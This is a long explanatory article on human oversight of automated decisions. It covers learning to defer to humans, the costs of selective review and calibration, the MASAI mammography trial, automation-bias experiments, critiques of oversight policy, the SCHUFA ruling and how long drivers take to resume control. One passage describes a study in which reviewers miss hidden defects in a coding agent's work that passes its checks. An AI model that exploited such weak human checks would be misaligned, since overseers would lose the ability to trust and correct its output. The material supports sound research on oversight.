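Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by treating "hand over" as one more label. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object gets an eleventh output, and training strengthens that output on examples the person got right. Because the network learns to classify and to hand over at the same time, it can become more accurate on cases where the person is weak by giving up accuracy on those the person handles well. This isn't possible when a model is first trained to classify everything on its own and a confidence threshold is added afterwards.

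They tested this on small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and simulated an average person by drawing from those labels. This simulated person was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. A simpler system, which estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and chose the higher, reached 95.1 per cent, so it did no better than the person alone.

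The better result needed far more human work, though. The combined system handed over 48 per cent of the photographs, compared with 21 per cent for the simpler one. Its training penalised mistakes but not consultations. For 10,000 photographs, the combined system would need about 2,800 extra consultations to avoid 120 errors, or about 23 per error. At $3 per consultation, avoiding an error would cost about $70, which is worthwhile if an error costs $500 but not if it costs $20.

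Handing cases to a person can also make a system less fair, even if the person is fair. In another of their experiments, a model that screened tweets for hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer. When the simpler system divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points. An organisation therefore has to measure the whole system, because good results from the model and the reviewer separately do not guarantee a good result together.

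Most of the people in this research are simulated. Madras and colleagues explain that real decision data are hard to obtain. A simulated expert does not improve with practice or change habits after learning which cases the model passes on. It also decides without seeing the model's answer, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate usually sees that answer first.

### Errors that escape the selection

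However good the shop's reviewers are, the 30 frauds among the 9,000 unchecked orders cost it $15,000 a day.

The loss grows when the model is confidently wrong. A fraudster who imitates a loyal customer may get a higher confidence score than many honest buyers, and the model can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. If the 1,000 least confident approvals contained five frauds instead of 70, selective review would cost $51,398 a day, more than no review at all. Reviewing 1,000 approvals chosen at random would cost less, $49,396, because they would contain about ten frauds.

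A small random sample of the unchecked outputs can reveal this problem. Reviewing 200 of the 9,000 orders each day would cost $600 in wages and, at the original detection rate, find about 16 frauds a month. Preventing those frauds would not save enough to pay for the reviews. But if reviewers start finding 50 a month, the shop knows that its confidence scores have stopped working.

Selection also works less well when the person and the model make the same mistakes. In Bernstein and colleagues' mammogram records, radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers (37 per cent) that the model would have cleared at a limit of 0.20, compared with 66 of the 641 (10 per cent) that it would have kept for them. If the radiologists and the model had erred independently, both would have missed about 38 cancers instead of 82. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the time.

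When the model and the reviewer miss the same cases, the calculation changes in two ways. A radiologist who rechecks images the model has cleared will catch fewer cancers than an overall detection rate of 83 per cent suggests, because q is only 63 per cent on those images. Skipping this recheck also does less harm than the model's error count suggests, because people would have missed many of those cancers anyway. An estimate of q is therefore most useful if it comes from the kind of cases the reviewer will receive.

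### What calibration and conformal prediction can repair

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 3 per cent of the orders it gives a 3 per cent chance of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, and then a threshold such as p* leads to wrong decisions about which orders to review, even though the formula is right. If the model gives a group of orders a 0.5 per cent chance of fraud when the true rate is 3 per cent, the shop ships them unchecked, although reviewing them would have saved about $8.60 per order.

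Developers can often correct this after training. They take cases with known answers that the model has not seen, compare its stated probabilities with the actual error rates, and adjust the probabilities to fit. But the usual adjustments do not change the ranking of the cases. The shop would now have the right threshold, but the 1,000 most suspect orders would be the same as before, and the same 30 frauds would still be outside them. If 1 per cent of orders are fraudulent, a model that gives every order a 1 per cent chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but does not help the shop choose which orders to review.

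Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer chooses how often the set must contain the right one, say 99 per cent of the time, and runs the model on 999 cases with known answers. The developer then records the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each case and sorts the cases from highest to lowest. Suppose the probability in the 990th case is 7 per cent. For every new input, the set then includes each label with a probability of at least 7 per cent. The system acts if only "stop sign" qualifies, but passes the image to a person if "speed limit" does too.

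The 99 per cent guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets and so sends more cases to people. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, and the system acts only on those with a single label. Out of 10,000 sets, about 100 will lack the right answer. If 5,000 sets have a single label and all 100 failures are among them, the error rate among automated actions is 2 per cent, twice the rate across all cases. Some variants of the method directly control the error rate among the automated cases.

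Both techniques depend on new cases resembling the ones used for the adjustment. If fraudsters change their methods in June, probabilities fitted in May may be wrong, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Neither technique measures the reviewer's accuracy, so a case from a perfectly calibrated model can still go to a reviewer who is more likely than the model to get it wrong.

### When there are too few reviewers

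So far, each review has cost a fixed $3. In practice, a shop has a limited number of reviewers, so reviewing one order can mean leaving another unchecked. Suppose they have time for only 500 reviews a day, and the 500th most suspect order has a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Reviewing it saves about $17 after costs. Reviewing a different order instead makes sense only if that saves at least as much, so an order with a 2 per cent chance of fraud now ships unchecked, even though 2 per cent is well above p*. The $17 is also roughly what the shop should be willing to pay for one more review.

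Earlier research set fixed limits on expert review, such as a total number of consultations or a maximum workload for each expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a queue instead. When experts are busy, handing over another case delays those already waiting, so the delay a handover adds depends on the length of the line. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the queue and sends cases to a person at the same rate whether 50 are waiting or none. The paper compares its method with the best policy for the same queue, counting the costs of both expert review and waiting. Delay matters most when something has to stop until a person responds, such as a driverless car waiting for a remote operator's answer.

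*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's accuracy stays the same all day. Its system counts the cases it has already given the person and uses that count, together with the new case, to decide who should handle the new case. The organisation can set a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people. In the shop, if detection fell from 80 per cent in the morning to 40 per cent by evening, p* would double, and an order with a 1.2 per cent chance of fraud would be worth reviewing in the morning but not in the evening. The paper's model of fatigue leaves out recovery during breaks, because the count rises with every case a person handles and never falls.

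### The MASAI trial: who reads which mammogram?

Breast screening provides randomised evidence on using a model's score to allocate human attention. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a model could select which mammograms need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers found at screening.

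Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read each image before switching on marks that highlighted suspicious spots. For roughly the top 1 per cent of scores, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

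| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the program did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They still used their own judgement, recalling only 39 per cent of the women in the highest-risk category although their instructions favoured recall. Hernström and colleagues regard this as evidence that radiologists need to keep the final decision.

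The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, because finding more cancers does not prove that fewer were missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double-reading group. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if it was at most 20 per cent worse, and the interval's upper limit narrowly met that standard. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so the trial did not establish the 12 per cent reduction announced in The Lancet's press release, which ecancer reprinted as *AI-supported mammography screening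 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without. The difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because doctors diagnosed more cancers in the AI group over the whole period (420, against 355 in the other group). Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally ill, so much of the surplus probably consists of tumours that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, or never. Early detection may save lives in the first case, but it leads to needless treatment in the second. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous kind of early tumour, although they acknowledge that some of the intermediate ones may add to overdiagnosis.

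A person still read every image, so the trial supports using a model to decide who gets a second reader but provides no evidence for leaving out the first. It also can't separate the effect of this allocation from that of the program's other help. The marks may have led radiologists to tumours they would have overlooked, and the visible scores may have made them look harder at some images. The increase in detection was only about 20 per cent in the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest radiologists may have become better at working with the program as the trial went on.

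MASAI's 44 per cent reduction in readings saved a smaller share of radiologists' total working time. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, so the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided amount to about 400 to 800 hours over 20 months. The Norwegian researchers concluded that halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their day on other tasks. Whether the method saves money also depends on the price of the software, and economic analyses of MASAI were still under way in 2025.

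A Spanish trial, AITIC, went further and let the model clear low-risk mammograms without any radiologist. According to cancer.fr (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 64 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 15 per cent, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that each recall was no less likely to find cancer. The detection rate counts only the cancers found, so judging the cleared images also requires counting interval cancers, as MASAI did.

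Other trials used the model differently. In one, it replaced one of the two radiologists for every image, and in a Korean study it assisted a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, calculates an average effect across MASAI and these two trials but advises against using it, because the three trials addressed different questions.

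## How often do people catch the errors they are asked to catch?

In the shop example, reviewing every order pays only if reviewers catch at least 68 per cent of the frauds. Experiments on people who check automated systems have often found lower rates. In one, even very experienced radiologists reached the right answer less than half the time after seeing a wrong suggestion.

### What automation leaves to the person

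The classic explanation comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the shift watching a system that works, and has to take over when something happens that nobody planned for.

Watching an automated plant prepares an operator poorly for taking control of it. A skilled operator can move the plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes it oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches may end up performing like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

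Operators who take over suddenly in an emergency also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant and have no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Checking is even harder if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A loan officer has the same problem when reviewing a model that predicts defaults better than the officer does.

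Bainbridge drew on earlier research but ran no experiment, and the systems she described followed fixed rules. Her argument still applies to learned models because it doesn't depend on how the computer reaches its decisions. It also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

### Why people miss errors

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This effect, called vigilance decline, is one reason to be wary of designs that rely on a person watching a car drive itself. Uber relied on such a design before a fatal crash in 2018, in which the operator at the wheel was distracted. Making people keep a log may not help, because they can write down a number without noticing what it is.

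Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate model can therefore lower the detection rate of the people who check it. Sending them only suspicious cases has the opposite effect, because errors are more common among the cases they see. In the shop, 7 per cent of the selected orders were fraudulent instead of 1 per cent. The gain is smaller where errors or diseases are very rare. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all screening mammograms would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

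Complacency means checking less because the system has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The effect appeared when people had other tasks to do, but not when monitoring was their only job. Complacency therefore differs from fading attention, because a busy person may be alert but attending to something else. Checking less can even be a sensible use of time while the system is working.

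Automation bias affects people who are looking at the right thing but rely on the system's output. They may do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission), or follow an instruction that other information contradicts (an error of commission).

Finally, a person can lose situation awareness, the understanding of what a system is doing and will do next. They may then notice an alarm immediately and still choose the wrong response. Shorter shifts might help with fading attention, but they would not give this person the missing information.

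### A computer aid in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether a computer aid makes people miss problems they would otherwise notice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

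The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it caught 59 per cent of those six on average, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65 per cent of the time, catching the error in the other 35 per cent.

Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others, even though the aid made them poor at catching its mistakes. On average they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so knowing that a system makes mistakes evidently does not make people look for them.

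Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a companion study with pairs of pilots.

### More automation, worse recovery

These students either had an aid or did not, but other experiments have compared several degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage of the task or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently performance rises or falls as automation increases.

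As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (an average correlation of 0.51), but performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, tended to get worse (−0.34). The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to automate analysis more freely than decisions.

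The −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks, because it appears to rest on only two experiments. The correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts. The meta-analysis is a reason for plant designers to test what operators do after a failure, but it cannot predict the results of those tests.

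### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested professionals on familiar work in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the scale doctors use to record how suspicious an image looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

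| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still gave wrong grades for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and so treats the figures as a response to supposed AI advice, not as a rate to expect in a clinic. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* also reports that nobody read the images without suggestions. Some of the 12 images may therefore have been hard to grade even without a wrong suggestion.

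A stricter measure counts only cases where a person first gives the right answer and then changes it to match a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes this measure from an earlier review, which called such a change a "negative consultation".

A British experiment made the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten breast-screening readers to judge 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. For cancers that the program missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they paused on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

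The experiment was small, the readers always read the cases without AI first, and the program was deliberately wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Blind trust in the program also does not easily explain another result. When the program wrongly marked something in a healthy woman, the readers correctly cleared her more often with the program (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent). If they had obeyed the marks, they would have cleared fewer women. Perhaps low scores reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose marks scored 35 or less out of 100, and the number of readers who wanted to recall her fell from six to two. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both results without blind trust.

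These findings are consistent with the MASAI trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers. People can get worse at catching a model's errors while the system as a whole gets better. Suppose a program misses 10 per cent of cancers and readers' detection of those falls by 32 percentage points, which lowers their overall detection rate by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points in detecting the other 90 per cent would offset that loss, and any larger gain would raise the overall rate.

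Estimates of automation bias vary widely. In a Milan mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The Milan results show that experts are also susceptible, but rates measured on hurried online workers probably exaggerate the problem among professionals.

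### When the pair does worse than the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combined systems. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

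The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (effect size −0.54). One experiment shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

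Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, a loan officer who predicts defaults less well than the model will also struggle to spot its errors. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for handing cases to a person avoids this problem by comparing the person's performance with the model's on each kind of case.

The experiments predate today's models, and their results varied widely, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians with access gained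 little of that advantage.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safety check, because it counts every error equally. A shop reviewer who stops one fraud and wrongly blocks 20 honest orders adds a net 19 errors. But if the fraud would have cost $500 and the lost orders together cost $400, the shop is $100 better off before paying the reviewer.

Errors can also be hard to catch because a software agent's work can look finished when it isn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that those checks did not reveal. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran general checks that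 could not have exposed the defect, while others produced evidence of it but misread it. An employer therefore can't infer much about the detection rate from a reviewer's confidence. Bainbridge asked in 1983 for automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a model that writes plausible code often fails in ways that are hard to notice.

### Which remedies work?

Several experiments support asking people to decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, gives trainee radiologists the same advice and says it takes the least effort of any protection available, though he has not measured it. It adds little work only where a person would have done the whole task anyway. A loan officer who must assess every application from scratch saves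 no time, so this remedy suits a few selected cases.

People who make their own judgment before seeing advice can still change a right answer afterwards. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy and of the general public made an identification before they saw any advice, and the rate of automation bias was below 10 per cent in both groups. That is lower than in the mammography studies, but no group saw the advice first, so the order may not explain the low rate.

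Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task. For example, a clerk can check in seconds whether the account number on a flagged invoice differs from last month's, but an explanation that a customer's behaviour "resembles fraud" gives the clerk nothing specific to check.

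Skitka's second experiment tested training on 144 students in the same kind of simulated flight. Students given an ordinary briefing followed 64 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, while those taught about automation bias and how to prevent it followed 43 per cent. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid did not alert them. That makes sense, because a wrong instruction at least gives a trained person something to check. Alberdi et al. (2009) likewise warn that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance.

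A second person did not help in that experiment either. But the two students worked side by side, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do. The result therefore does not test the EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match.

Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable helps them catch errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers held some pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable for their performance in test flights, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been held accountable, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

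Making errors easier to correct looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers will therefore probably catch fewer errors if they can approve an output with one click but must write a justification for every refusal.

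Planted errors measure the detection rate directly. A shop could mix ten known frauds into the 1,000 orders its reviewers see each day, making sure that none of the ten can ship. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the 200 frauds planted over 20 days, the true rate would probably lie between about 53 and 67 per cent. At $3 a review, checking the planted orders would cost $600. The shop could also use planted errors to see whether new training or a new screen has changed the detection rate.

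It is less clear whether planted errors make people more alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback improved later searches for rare targets. But Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop's method avoids this loss of trust if reviewers know that some orders are tests and learn afterwards which ones they missed.

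The case for rotating staff is mostly indirect. If attention fades after half an hour, it seems reasonable to change the person watching before then, but rotation does not restore lost skills. For that, Bainbridge proposes letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The first idea has some experimental support. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people who temporarily took a task back from the computer were later better at noticing its failures.

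### When a check excuses a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. Evidence like that above led him to conclude that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems appear acceptable. An agency can answer a complaint about a biased risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

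Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Even a weak check can still be worth having if it is selective. If the shop's reviewers caught only 20 per cent of frauds, about the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion, selective review would still save about $3,600 a day, while full review would lose about $24,000 a day. A poor detection rate is therefore a reason to choose the cases better and keep measuring.

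This reply compares a checked system with an unchecked one, which is the right comparison for a shop that will automate anyway. Green compares the checked system with not using the system at all. If officials catch 40 per cent of a risk score's errors, they prevent 40 per cent of the harm the score would have done alone. But if the agency adopted the score only because officials would check it, the check helped cause the remaining 60 per cent, which has to be weighed against the errors of the old method. A check can therefore be worth having in a system that should not be in use. The savings may also go to the agency while the errors harm the people it judges.

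Checking also achieves nothing if the reviewer cannot refuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a largely nominal decision in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score. The company outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that lenders made the decisions.

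EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a person's credit score, the calculation is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to grant or refuse credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step had counted, applicants would have had no protection. The lender could not have explained the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

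The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The law allows automated decisions, subject to safeguards, where a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The court also didn't say how many refusals an officer must overturn for the decision to count as human. Agreement alone proves little, since an officer who agrees with an accurate score 99 times in 100 may have checked every case. The officer's response to a wrong score is better evidence. An officer who sees only the score cannot find the error, and one who needs a manager's permission to lend against the score may find the error and still refuse the loan.

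## Can a driver take over in time?

A driver who has to correct a car may have only two or three seconds, and the car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong. Whether that is enough time depends on what the driver was doing beforehand, how the car signals the driver to take over, and what it does if the driver doesn't respond.

### Who has to act?

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). For human checks, the important difference between the levels is who must act when the system fails.

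With driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2), the car may steer and keep its distance, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and correct mistakes without waiting for a warning. With conditional automation (Level 3), as *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* explains, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away, but has to take control when the car meets something outside those conditions and issues a takeover request. In driverless operation (Levels 4 and 5), the car must reach a safe state by itself, even if the company running it also employs remote helpers.

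A Level 2 driver can in principle see a hazard coming, but a Level 3 driver may be watching a film and so depends on the car to detect its own limits and request a takeover early enough. If the car misreads the road without detecting a problem, it won't issue a takeover request.

### From the chime to the steering wheel

A driver is typing a message while the car drives itself along a motorway. A chime sounds because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, understand what is wrong and where the other cars are, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then put down the phone and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence. The steps can overlap, so a driver's hands may be on the wheel before the driver knows which way to turn it. According to *Towards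 Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the time drivers need to get ready physically hardly changes between situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate input. Many count an input once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. Takeover time therefore excludes the time the car then needs to slow down or change lanes. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 108 metres during a three-second takeover, and stopping under hard braking takes roughly another 93 metres.

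For this reason, Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver takes over. In the reviewed experiments, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car that gives its driver only the average takeover time leaves no time to avoid an obstacle.

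### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and were occasionally prompted to take over in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres during the fastest takeover and about 800 during the slowest. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer to take over, and their times varied more, as Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. In a press release, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton urged designers to consider the whole range of times and not just the average.

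Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation measures variation between these averages, not between individual drivers, so a designer cannot use it to estimate what share of drivers would respond within, say, five seconds. Conditions with a slower average also tended to have a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver will probably slow the slowest drivers even more.

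To find out what makes drivers slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
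| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

(* Based on five or fewer studies.)

Holding a phone delayed drivers much more than looking at a fixed screen did. Drivers responded faster with practice, which suggests that laboratory averages underestimate how long ordinary drivers take, since they may go months without a takeover request.

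The first row of the table makes the others harder to interpret, because drivers seem to use the time they have. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier experiments and found that drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over did so after 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average. The slowest average in the meta-analysis, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may have been able to take over sooner. But a fast response is not necessarily a good one. Liang and colleagues report that tight time limits lead drivers to overreact, for instance by braking or steering too sharply.

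Almost all of these experiments took place in simulators, where drivers face no real danger. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. That is quicker than most of the simulator results, but if these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over. Real cars may also give much less warning than the simulated ones. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before crossing the line, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even the fastest group average in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow.

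Researchers have not agreed on a time budget. Many experiments use seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that long, and other researchers suggest budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. More time isn't always better, because a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver needs and add a suitable buffer. This is promising but unproven, and it would make the handover depend on a prediction about the driver as well as one about the road.

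Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and no practical deadline can cover all of them. If 10,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day and one driver in 100 misses the deadline, there will be 100 missed deadlines a day. The designer therefore has to decide what the car does when a driver misses the deadline.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's designers had made that decision for their test cars, and it contributed to a death. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 miles an hour along a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was meant to do all the driving on its route, while an operator behind the wheel watched and intervened if necessary. A woman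 was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

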